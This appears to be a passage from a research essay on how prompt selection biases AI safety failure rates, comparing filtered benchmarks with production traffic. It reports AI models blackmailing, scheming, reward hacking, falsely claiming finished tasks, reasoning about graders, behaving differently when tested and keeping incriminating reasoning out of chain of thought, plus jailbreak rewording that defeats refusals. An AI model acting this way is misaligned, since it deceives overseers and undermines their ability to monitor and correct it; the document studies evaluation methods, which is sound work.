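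*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, used a stricter filter and still showed some regression toward the mean. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could answer, and for multiple-choice questions they required the models to do worse than random guessing on average. They logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions to human reviewers. On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attributed these above-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and advised against reading small changes near zero as progress.

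*Humanity's Last Exam* also says that its low scores are partly by design. Models of the time scored over 90% on MMLU, an older academic test, and under 15% on the new one. The newer questions are also much harder for people, so the filter accounts for only part of that gap. Neither score measures how often the models got users' academic questions wrong.

### A successor that fails on other prompts

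Prompts kept because an old model failed on them can also give a biased failure rate for a new model. Let p be the old model's chance of failing on a prompt and q the new model's. The new model's failure rate on the kept prompts is E[pq]/E[p], which equals its true rate plus Cov(p, q)/E[p]. The kept prompts therefore overstate its failure rate only to the extent that it tends to fail on the same prompts as the old model.

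Here, a prompt is hard for a model if the model fails on it half the time. In the first pool above, 1% of prompts are hard for the old model. If 1% are also hard for the new model, and it fails on the rest one time in a thousand, both models have the same true failure rate of 0.6%.

| Share of the old model's hard prompts that are also hard for the new model | New model's failure rate on the kept prompts | New model's true failure rate |
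|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 0.6% |
| Half | 21% | 0.6% |
| None | 0.2% | 0.6% |

In the last row the new model looks more than 200 times as safe as the old one, although users would see just as many failures. Even if twice as many prompts were hard for the new model, with no overlap with the old model's hard prompts, it would fail on only about 0.3% of the kept set. An old model's failures make a good regression test (a check that old faults have not returned), but they include few of the new model's own faults. For the same reason, filtering prompts with one model can distort a ranking of several.

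An audit of social bias in language models shows how much failures can carry over from one model to another. It used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a statement supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. In the BBNLI dataset, the claims are stereotypes and the right answer is always "neither". Models got about 95% of it right. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) varied the wording of the claims, kept a new claim only if at least one of three models got it wrong, and checked the ones they kept by hand. Average accuracy across four models fell to 57.5% on the new set.

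Baldini and colleagues left one of the four models, AlBERT, out of the filter to see whether the difficulty would transfer. AlBERT got 68.9% right. It failed far more often than models had on the original set, but less often than the three filtering models, which got about 54% right on average. The new wording probably made some claims harder for every model, and the filter then added difficulty that was partly specific to the three models used in it. Baldini and colleagues also added a mirror image of each claim, with the social groups swapped, and did not filter these additions.

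Wei and colleagues made a similar check on SimpleQA by running Anthropic's models, which had not supplied any of the answers used in filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were also hard for a model from another developer. It also gave fewer wrong answers, 36.1% compared with 60.8%, mainly because it declined to answer about a third of the questions. The filter may have contributed to that difference. It dropped questions that OpenAI's models had all either answered correctly or declined to answer, so it favoured questions on which those models tend to guess.

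The check supports the claim that SimpleQA is hard for leading models in general. It is not evidence that GPT-4o's error rate on the factual questions people normally ask is close to 60.8%, because a question that every model answers correctly could not enter the set.

### Filters also collect mistakes in the test

A filter keeps whatever the test records as a failure, including errors made by the grader or the answer key. Suppose that 1% of the questions in a pool have a wrong answer in the key, and that a model is always marked wrong on those and gets 10% of the others wrong. After one round of filtering, about 9% of the kept questions have a wrong key. Repeating the filter raises this share, because a model that answers these questions correctly is marked wrong every time.

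Wei and colleagues limited the problem by having a second trainer answer every question independently and dropping those where the two disagreed. They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was still faulty. An evaluator who filters prompts without such a check should expect a much higher error rate in the kept set than in the pool.

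A filter that keeps every wrong answer can also fill a bias test with real errors that have nothing to do with bias. Baldini and colleagues found that their models got some claims wrong in the same way whichever social group the claim named. They call this brittleness, a general sensitivity to wording, and count it separately from bias.

### Scenarios revised until the behaviour appears

A tester who edits one scenario until a model misbehaves is also filtering on failure, but among drafts of one prompt instead of among different prompts. The scenario in the blackmail study described earlier came about this way, as did the first scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues. Question writers can also filter through editing. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

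Part of the resulting bias comes from chance. Suppose a tester writes twenty versions of a scenario, runs each ten times and picks the version with the most failures. If the model's true failure rate is 10% on all twenty, there is about a 77% chance that at least one version will fail three or more times, and a 23% chance that one will fail four or more times. The tester would then report a failure rate of 30% or 40% for a version that is no worse than the others.

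Fresh runs of the chosen version remove this part of the error but not the other. If the edits really did make the scenario more likely to produce blackmail, the high rate will persist, and it will still apply to a situation the tester built for that purpose. A useful report therefore gives the number of versions the tester tried and the rates on the first and last versions.

### Harmful requests that are easy to refuse

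The selection routes described so far mostly raise the failure rate, at least for the model used to filter the prompts, but vivid prompts can also lower it. A request that openly states a criminal purpose is horrifying to read, but it is also easy for a model to recognise, and developers train their models to refuse such requests. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain an unusual number of openly criminal phrases, and they argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write that way. Ten models that refused roughly 90% or more of the original requests complied with about 80% or more after the overt wording was removed.

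A low failure rate on the original wording is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who takes a little care. Suppose a model fails on 1% of overtly worded requests and 20% of careful ones. If nine in ten test prompts are overt, the test failure rate is 2.9%. If nine in ten real attacks are carefully worded, the real failure rate is 18.1%, about six times the test rate.

The high rates that Golchin and Wetter measured on the reworded requests come from a single rewriting procedure, and a language model judged the replies. Only a sample of real attackers' requests could show what they send. The result also does not mean that ordinary users face a greater risk than the benchmarks suggested, since most of them request nothing of the kind. AdvBench as written probably gives a failure rate that is too low for attackers' requests. For ordinary traffic, the rate could be too high or too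 low, depending on how often models fail there compared with how often they fail on blatant criminal requests.

### Category weights

Benchmark authors often want to cover every type of harm, and may do so by giving each category the same number of prompts. A rare category then counts as much as a common one in the overall failure rate. In the worked example, a set with equal numbers of everyday, sensitive and pressing requests would have a failure rate of 7.0%, about 140 times the true rate in traffic.

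Equal weights can also make the rate too low. In Yu and colleagues' figures for Claude 3 Haiku, the model answers an average of 10.4% of the harmful prompts when all four categories have equal weight. The two categories it refuses least are also the most common in real conversations, so weighting the categories by their shares of real queries raises the average to 15.4%, or to 18.5% if the violence and sexual-content shares were swapped by mistake in the paper. Equal weights are reasonable for finding out which categories a model handles badly, as long as the report gives each category's rate separately.

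Random sampling doesn't solve this if the pool has an artificial mix. TRACE, a benchmark for guardrail models (programs that screen prompts and replies for unsafe content), takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark, and its safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts by language and type of risk and drew 1% at random from each group. The share of each harm in TRACE therefore reflects the category sizes that S-Eval's developers chose. In total, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, far more than in most real services.

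The 57% matters because Wu and colleagues score guardrails with the F1-score, which combines the share of unsafe content that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A guardrail that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1-score of 0.91 when 57% of prompts are unsafe, but 0.15 when 1% are, because most of its alarms are then false. Estimating its performance in a particular service requires its catch rate, its false-alarm rate and that service's share of unsafe prompts.

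### Near-duplicates

Near-copies of a request give it extra weight, even if nobody intended it. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its requests having a near-duplicate at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a matching GSM8K sample.

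These shares depend on the threshold, and Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that there is no generally accepted one. Two requests that begin with the same words but ask for different things may also score as similar. The same method found few duplicates in GSM8K, which gives the results some support, but mathematics problems vary in their stories and numbers in a way that short demands for criminal instructions may not. This objection applies least to the many almost exact copies found at a threshold of 0.99.

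Duplicates can raise or lower a failure rate. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts are near-copies of one request, and the model has a 10% chance of failing each of the other 60, which are distinct. The expected failure rate is 6% if the model refuses the repeated request and 46% if it complies. Models refuse most AdvBench requests as written, so repeated refusals there make a model look more thoroughly tested than it is. They also make the result look more precise than it is. In the example, a confidence interval computed as if all 100 prompts were independent would count the model's reaction to one request 40 times.

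## Comparing selected prompts with ordinary use

The most direct way to see how much selection changes a failure rate is to measure one model on both selected prompts and ordinary use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model it released in March 2026. The selected inputs were its Challenging Prompts, the production conversations mentioned earlier in which a previous model had misbehaved. OpenAI warns in the safety report that accompanied the model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

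For ordinary use, Williams and colleagues had an automated grader mark the model's last reply in each of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 during two weeks in March. The table lists the two rates, and the last column gives the first divided by the second after converting them to the same unit.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in production, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
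|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
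| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In seven categories, the failure rate on selected prompts is between about 60 and 1,200 times the rate in production. For harassment, GPT-5.4 failed on one in five selected prompts and about one in 1,600 production replies. In the other two categories, the model passed every selected prompt but sometimes failed in production.

The order of the categories changes as well. On the selected prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on graphic violence as on sexual content, while in production sexual-content failures were eight times as common as graphic-violence failures. A team that used the test to decide what to fix first would start with harassment and violence. The two orders still have a rank correlation of about 0.78 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated), so the selected prompts give some information about which categories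 are troublesome.

The covariance formula from the first section also gives the ratio a meaning. Dividing F(Q) by F(P) gives

F(Q) / F(P) = Σ P(x) r(x) f(x) / Σ P(x) f(x),

which is the average of the importance ratio r over the failures that happen in real use. In the worked example this was about 250. If the two columns differed only in the choice of prompts, the figure for graphic violence would mean that the kinds of conversation behind those production failures are, on average, about 1,230 times as common in the test set as in traffic. A ratio of zero would mean that the set contains none of the kinds of conversation on which the model still fails.

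The zeros may also be due to luck. Three hundred prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000, which is far above any rate in the production column. The extremism prompts can catch failures. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the three earlier models have perfect scores on them, but GPT-5.5 fails on 7.5%.

The table covers only nine of the twenty behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, because OpenAI had no Challenging Prompts score for the rest. Several of the missing behaviours are much more common. In 322 replies per 100,000, GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise, and in 259 it claimed to have finished a task that it had not done. These failures are less vivid than hate speech or graphic violence, but each occurs more than twice as often as the most common failure in the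 table.

### What else differs between the two measurements

The ratios reflect more than selection bias, since the two columns differ in more than the prompts. OpenAI runs Challenging Prompts on the model alone, whereas production replies come from a system with further safeguards, which should lower the failure rate. The March system card allows a comparison without this difference. Before release, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in a sample of recent conversations with its predecessor GPT-5.2, also without the other safeguards. In the same seven categories, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts was about 130 to 1,270 times the rate on this sample. The extra safeguards therefore explain little of the gap.

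Grader error is a bigger worry, because false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare, as in the worked example. One wrong flag in 10,000 sound replies would account for most of the production figure for graphic violence, and the true ratio would be larger than the measured one. A grader that missed more failures in production than in the test would make the true ratio smaller, but it would have to miss nearly all of them to bring the ratio down to 1. For hate, where the measured ratio is 150, it would have to miss more than 99 in every 100.

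The selected set also contains errors. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text containing hateful material, and its policies allow such translations. As noted earlier, selecting prompts that models failed tends to collect such mistakes.

OpenAI's published scores for older models also change from one system card to the next. GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing in the March card and 1.0% in the April card. OpenAI notes that it re-runs the latest version of each older model and that the tests vary somewhat, but a sixteenfold change is larger than most of the differences between models that readers would look for in the table.

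The production figures also come from a selected sample. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats. People may well prefer a Temporary Chat for a request they find embarrassing or risky. If so, the published rates would be too low for ChatGPT as a whole. The two sets of prompts may also differ in length, since OpenAI described the selected conversations as running over many turns when it introduced them with GPT-5.

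The ratio changes over time, even within a category. For earlier models, the ratio for hate, calculated from the same paper, was about 1,030 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. The ratio for harassment was steadier, at about 340 for GPT-5.2 and 330 for GPT-5.4. In a separate fairness test, OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and divides the result by ten before reporting it. No single divisor would work for the categories in the table, where the ratio varies twentyfold.

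### Predicting whether a new model will be worse

A developer might not need the exact failure rate if selected prompts showed whether a new model would fail more or less often than the old one. Williams and colleagues checked this in the same nine categories for three successive upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, for a total of 27 predictions. They compared Challenging Prompts with deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next reply in a random sample of past conversations.

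| Change in the production rate | Number of cases | Challenging Prompts right | Deployment simulation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times, up or down | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Smaller | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| All | 27 | 16 | 20 |

The middle row follows from the other two. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance, which is unsurprising because production rates drift anyway. In the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes OpenAI made during a deployment may explain some of the weekly variation.

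For larger changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did about as well as chance. Random guessing would get 12 or more right about once in 600 attempts if the cases were independent, which they are not quite. The simulation's one mistake was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but production failures rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Challenging Prompts also got the direction wrong in that case.

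Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses on larger changes come from extremism, where it produced no failures from any of the four models and so gave no prediction. Without extremism, it gets 7 of 10 right and the simulation gets 9 of 10, a much narrower gap. GPT-5.4 is the only launch for which the team fixed the simulation's predictions before looking at the outcomes. Each method got seven of nine directions right in that launch, but the simulation caught all four of the larger changes and Challenging Prompts caught two.

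Even those two depend on which figures for GPT-5.2 are used. In the March card, GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the hate prompts and 0.9% of those about minors, so GPT-5.4's 5.7% and 3.4% correctly indicated a rise. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's failure rates as 7.3% and 5.2%, with GPT-5.4's unchanged. On those figures, the selected prompts indicate a fall in both categories and would have missed all four of the larger changes.

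In some cases, as in the worked example, the test rate and the production rate moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while production failures fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. In other cases the test rate moved in the right direction but by a misleading amount. With GPT-5.2, the failure rate on test prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, a drop of about 90%, while the production rate fell from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000, a drop of about a quarter.

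OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still reports Challenging Prompts results, with the same warning. It also cautions readers about a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse less often than Astra. This is expected because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. To check how far Astra's robustness generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, but this does not correct for the bias from targeting earlier models.

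### Models that recognise a test

A test rate can also differ from the rate in use because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave the full transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, they searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. Third, they searched it for any reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee the model, which they call metagaming.

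| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
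| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook production conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

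A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests while working. On AIME, the detector was almost always right, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning seldom mentioned grading. On the alignment tests, by contrast, the model's reasoning about oversight seemed to affect its decisions. A monitor rated this effect from 0 to 100, and the average was 50.5 on the scheming tests, 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. Results also varied widely within each group, and the rate of reasoning about oversight ranged from 0% to 96% among the scheming tests.

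These figures come from what the model writes down, so they may be too low. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence in newer models.

Evaluation awareness is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the first table. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would fail less often on the test than in use, but GPT-5.4 failed far more often on the test in seven of nine categories. Awareness could have made that gap smaller and might have contributed to the two zeros. But Challenging Prompts are real conversations, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its tests drawn from production traffic do not have this problem. That is plausible, though Williams and colleagues did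 not run their detector on Challenging Prompts.

Selection and awareness are harder to separate for invented scenarios such as the blackmail study. In the notation used here, selection changes the weight each input gets, while awareness changes f(x), the chance of failure on the input itself. The two can also work in opposite directions. A scenario may be a thousand times more dangerous than ordinary use and still understate how often the model would fail in the same situation outside a test. Knowing how rare the situation is would correct the weight but not the error in f(x).

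### When selected and ordinary prompts agree

Some evidence points the other way. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 ordinary conversations from WildChat. Each model wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether the reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of what to look for. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the ranking with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to probe for deception, help with misuse, evasion of oversight and similar high-stakes behaviour.

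Eleven models had results from both an invented test aimed at rare, serious misbehaviour and a sample of everyday chats, and the two rankings were almost the same. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came out in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they do not know which is right. One is that WildChat results reflect how safe a model is in general, so a model that handles everyday requests well also tends to behave well under pressure. The other is that common faults largely determine Petri's overall score. A model can lose points in a Petri conversation for inventing facts, misjudging when to refuse or following instructions badly, without any of the dramatic behaviour the scenario was meant to draw out. In that case, the agreement shows that both tests measure general quality and gives little reason to think WildChat measures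 high-stakes behaviour.

Some of the agreement may come from including both old and new models. Sheahan and Carroll plotted both sets of scores against release date and found similar trends. If newer models do better on everything, even two unrelated tests will rank the models in much the same order. Evidence on closely related models supports this explanation. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would have the lower production failure rate in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 53 of 55 pairs (96%) in the comparison with Petri. Pooling all kinds of failure into one score probably also raised agreement in the Petri comparison.

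Two details of the method also call for caution. Some models in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred their names from their release dates. An OpenAI model also judged the WildChat replies, which might favour other OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order (rho 0.971). Because both judges come from OpenAI, this checks the consistency of the judging but does not test for favouritism.

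WildChat is a rough substitute for ordinary use today. Volunteers contributed the conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to older models. Two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions of production failure rates based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the failures most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as for other failures.

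A rank correlation of 0.973 is compatible with the ratios in the first table, since ranks depend only on the order of the rates. If Petri overstated every model's failure rate by a factor of 500, the ranking would stay the same. The result is good evidence that a selected test can correctly rank models of very different quality. It is much weaker evidence about two similar models, or about one category of failure, which is where Challenging Prompts went wrong.

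### The dispute over human overconfidence

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In a typical experiment on confidence, volunteers answer questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Across many studies, average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers (the overconfidence effect), and the gap grew with the difficulty of the questions (the hard-easy effect). Rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to remove overconfidence, and many researchers concluded that people are bad judges of their own knowledge.

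In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. They proposed that people who don't know an answer rely on a cue. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger might ask which has a football team in the top division. Among pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 people where only one had such a team, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this cue with 91% confidence is therefore well calibrated over a random sample of such pairs.

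Experimenters may prefer surprising pairs, though. If they pick pairs for which the cue is wrong half the time, the same person will still be 91% confident but right only 50% of the time. This looks like overconfidence of 41 percentage points, although the person has judged the cue correctly. Gigerenzer and colleagues claimed that people judge their knowledge well when the questions are a representative sample from a defined class, and reported two experiments that confirmed the theory's predictions about when the two effects appear, disappear or reverse. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) traces the idea of sampling materials at random from the environment to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who called it representative design.

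Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added that part of the hard-easy effect comes from how overconfidence is calculated. It is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a set of questions on which people happen to do badly automatically gets a high score. The limits of the confidence scale contribute too, because nobody can be more than 100% sure of an easy answer. They also accused the field of sustaining the idea of an overconfidence bias by attending to particular data sets, which is selection among studies instead of questions.

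Harvey (1997) reported that some overconfidence remained when researchers used representative questions, so the choice of questions accounted for only part of the effect. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the conditions under which the hard-easy effect appears, and concluded that almost any kind of judge will show it in almost any situation. Observing it is therefore very weak evidence that people are biased. A high failure rate on prompts that testers picked for their difficulty is similarly weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because a fairly safe model would produce it too.

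Koriat (2018) raised a different objection, which applies to the proposed remedy. Even a representative sample can mislead when reality is skewed with respect to the question. Chatbot users who learn that a model refuses certain requests, for example, may stop making them. A random sample of last month's conversations would then contain few of the requests they would make of a later model that refused less.

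## Testing for selection bias without deployment data

Williams and colleagues could compare selected prompts with real ChatGPT traffic because they work at OpenAI. An academic, a regulator or a company choosing a model usually has only the prompt set, some account of how its makers built it, and access to the models. With these, they can run several checks, each of which can show that a published failure rate depends on how the prompts were chosen, though none gives the failure rate in ordinary use.

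### Running the prompts again

The easiest check is to send every prompt to the same model several more times and compare the new failure rate with the rate at selection. If the makers kept only prompts on which the model had failed in a single run, the rate at selection was 100%. A clear fall means that some prompts entered the set by luck, and is an example of the regression to the mean described earlier.

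Running each prompt ten times gives more information than running it once. Suppose that 200 kept prompts fail half the time overall when rerun. If each has a 50% chance of failing, hardly any will fail in all ten runs or in none. If the set mixes prompts that nearly always fail with prompts that failed once by accident, most will fail in nearly all ten runs or in almost none. In the second case, the model nearly always handles about 100 of the prompts well, and the evaluator can identify them from the ten runs.

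The rerun needs the same model version, instructions, randomness setting and grader as the original, since changing any of these could also change the rate. If the makers ran the model with randomness switched off, it will give almost the same reply every time, so the rerun will reproduce the old rate even if luck produced it. Slightly rewording each prompt is then a better check, because the luck comes from the exact wording.

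A stable failure rate across reruns does not rule out selection bias, because a prompt that makes a model fail nine times in ten will keep doing so however rarely anyone sends it. Rerunning the set also gives no information about the prompts its makers discarded, though their records sometimes do. By the counts given earlier for Humanity's Last Exam, only about one in five attempts to write a question the models would get wrong reached human review, while GPT-4o failed on 97% of the finished set.

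### Adding a model from outside the selection

The next check is to run a model that played no part in choosing the prompts. The checks of this kind on SimpleQA and on Baldini and colleagues' social-bias set, both described earlier, used one outside model or a few from one developer. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter.

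They used four datasets with known answers. Two were natural language inference, the same task as in the social-bias set, and two were multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They trained each filtering model briefly on part of a dataset, then used it to turn every item into a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training items and removed every test item that most of the classifiers got right, repeating this until few easy items were left. Separately, they trained all 18 models fully on the same tasks and scored each one on every filtered version, averaging over repeated runs.

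The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking also depended on which model had done the filtering. On the two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied with the filter. On the inference datasets, filtering with a strong model badly distorted the ranking. Phang and colleagues point out that noise explains part of this. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places.

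When the filter and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, no tested model rose in the rankings, and all but the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places. Noise does not explain this, because random reshuffling would move some models up and others down.

The likely reason is that much of what is easy for a model is settled before any task-specific training. Two models with the same starting point tend to get the same items right and wrong. Removing the items that are easy for one also removes many that are easy for the other, so their shared mistakes make up more of what remains. In the earlier formula for a successor model, the two models' failure probabilities are strongly correlated, so the bias term is large. An unrelated model has different weak spots, so the filter leaves in more of the items that model can do.

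A smaller experiment with sets that people had written to fool a particular model showed the same pattern. In two of the three rounds of ANLI, a set of inference problems, that model was a version of RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about a third, which is what guessing would give, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, which Phang and colleagues had trained afresh, scored markedly below a third. A model scores that far below guessing only when the problems are a collection of its own mistakes.

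The models tested were text classifiers with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no task involved refusing a harmful request, so the size of the penalty may differ considerably in safety tests of chat models. The direction is probably the same, because it requires only that related models make similar mistakes. A new model from the filtering model's developer is therefore a poor choice of outsider.

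A recent safety benchmark shows how easily the models used to build a benchmark can also end up being tested on it. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built *SchemeArena*, a set of 400 simulated workplace tasks, to measure scheming. They ran four models on each candidate scenario and kept it if at least one schemed. Three of those four were also among the five models they then tested. One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had also helped write the scenarios and had judged which runs counted as scheming.

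A rule like this can make equally safe models look different. Suppose five models are equally safe, and each schemes in an independent random 20% of candidate scenarios. Filtering with four of them, and keeping only scenarios in which at least one schemed, leaves 59% of the scenarios. Each of the four then schemes in 34% of the kept scenarios, while the fifth schemes in 20%. This gap shrinks as the models' failures overlap more.

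If a model that wasn't used to filter the prompts fails less often than the model that was, the cause could be selection bias, or the outside model could be safer. Testing several outside models from different developers helps distinguish these explanations, and so does adding a second, unfiltered prompt set. If the filtering model does worse than the outside models on the filtered set but about as well on the unfiltered set, selection bias is the best explanation.

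If an outside model fails at the same rate, the prompts are hard for models in general, but they may still be very rare in use. An outside model also won't expose the wrong answer keys that filters collect, because it fails on those items too. In the two inference datasets, stronger filters kept more of the items on which the original five human annotators had disagreed.

### Comparing filtered and unfiltered prompts

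Some benchmark makers filter only part of their set, which allows a more direct comparison. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested their early questions on GPT-3 175B, then OpenAI's largest model, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. Using what they had learned, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

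Human judges scored each answer's truth from 0 to 1, counting answers such as "I don't know" as true. The filtered scores below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones.

| Model | Truth score, filtered questions | Truth score, unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, with the instructions used in filtering | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
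| GPT-3 175B, with instructions to avoid common myths | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

GPT-3 scored half as well on the questions that had survived its own filter. The other three models, which took no part in the filtering, showed little or no difference. With sets of this size, chance could produce GPT-J's difference of 0.05, but GPT-3's 0.14 is far outside that range. In the second row, the same model with different instructions showed almost no penalty, much like the models that took no part in the filtering. The filter had therefore picked out the weaknesses of one model under one set of instructions.

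The test detects bias when the model used for filtering fails more often on the filtered half than on the unfiltered half and unrelated models do not. It measures only the bias the filter added. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions expecting some people and models to answer them falsely, so these questions are not a sample of what people ask. GPT-3 scored only 0.28 on them. Lin and colleagues say their questions did not come from a deployed system and so could make a model look more or less truthful than it would be in use.

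TruthfulQA includes two further experiments on why the models failed. The first changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies come from instead of fortune cookies. The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well on these. The second used a program to paraphrase the original questions, and scores hardly changed. Together these results suggest that the misconceptions caused most of the failures and odd phrasing caused few. They also show how much the choice of subject alone can raise a failure rate, since the edited questions had the same form.

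An evaluator who receives only a filtered set can ask the makers for the rejected prompts. If those are gone, the evaluator can have people write new prompts to the same brief and keep every one. This takes more human work than the earlier checks, and the new writers may interpret the brief differently.

### Varying the details of a scenario

Scenario tests often use only a few situations, sometimes one, so there may be no rejected prompts to compare with them. The evaluator can instead vary details that should matter little, or that the tester could easily have chosen differently, and report the whole spread of failure rates.

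Järviniemi and colleagues measured misbehaviour in 11 simulated environments and published the rate for every model in each one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one environment and in none of 1,448 runs in another, although both were email-assistant scenarios adapted from the blackmail study. Its median rate over the 11 environments was about 3%. Depending on the environment, a tester could have published 89%, 3% or 0% for the same model, each based on more than a thousand runs.

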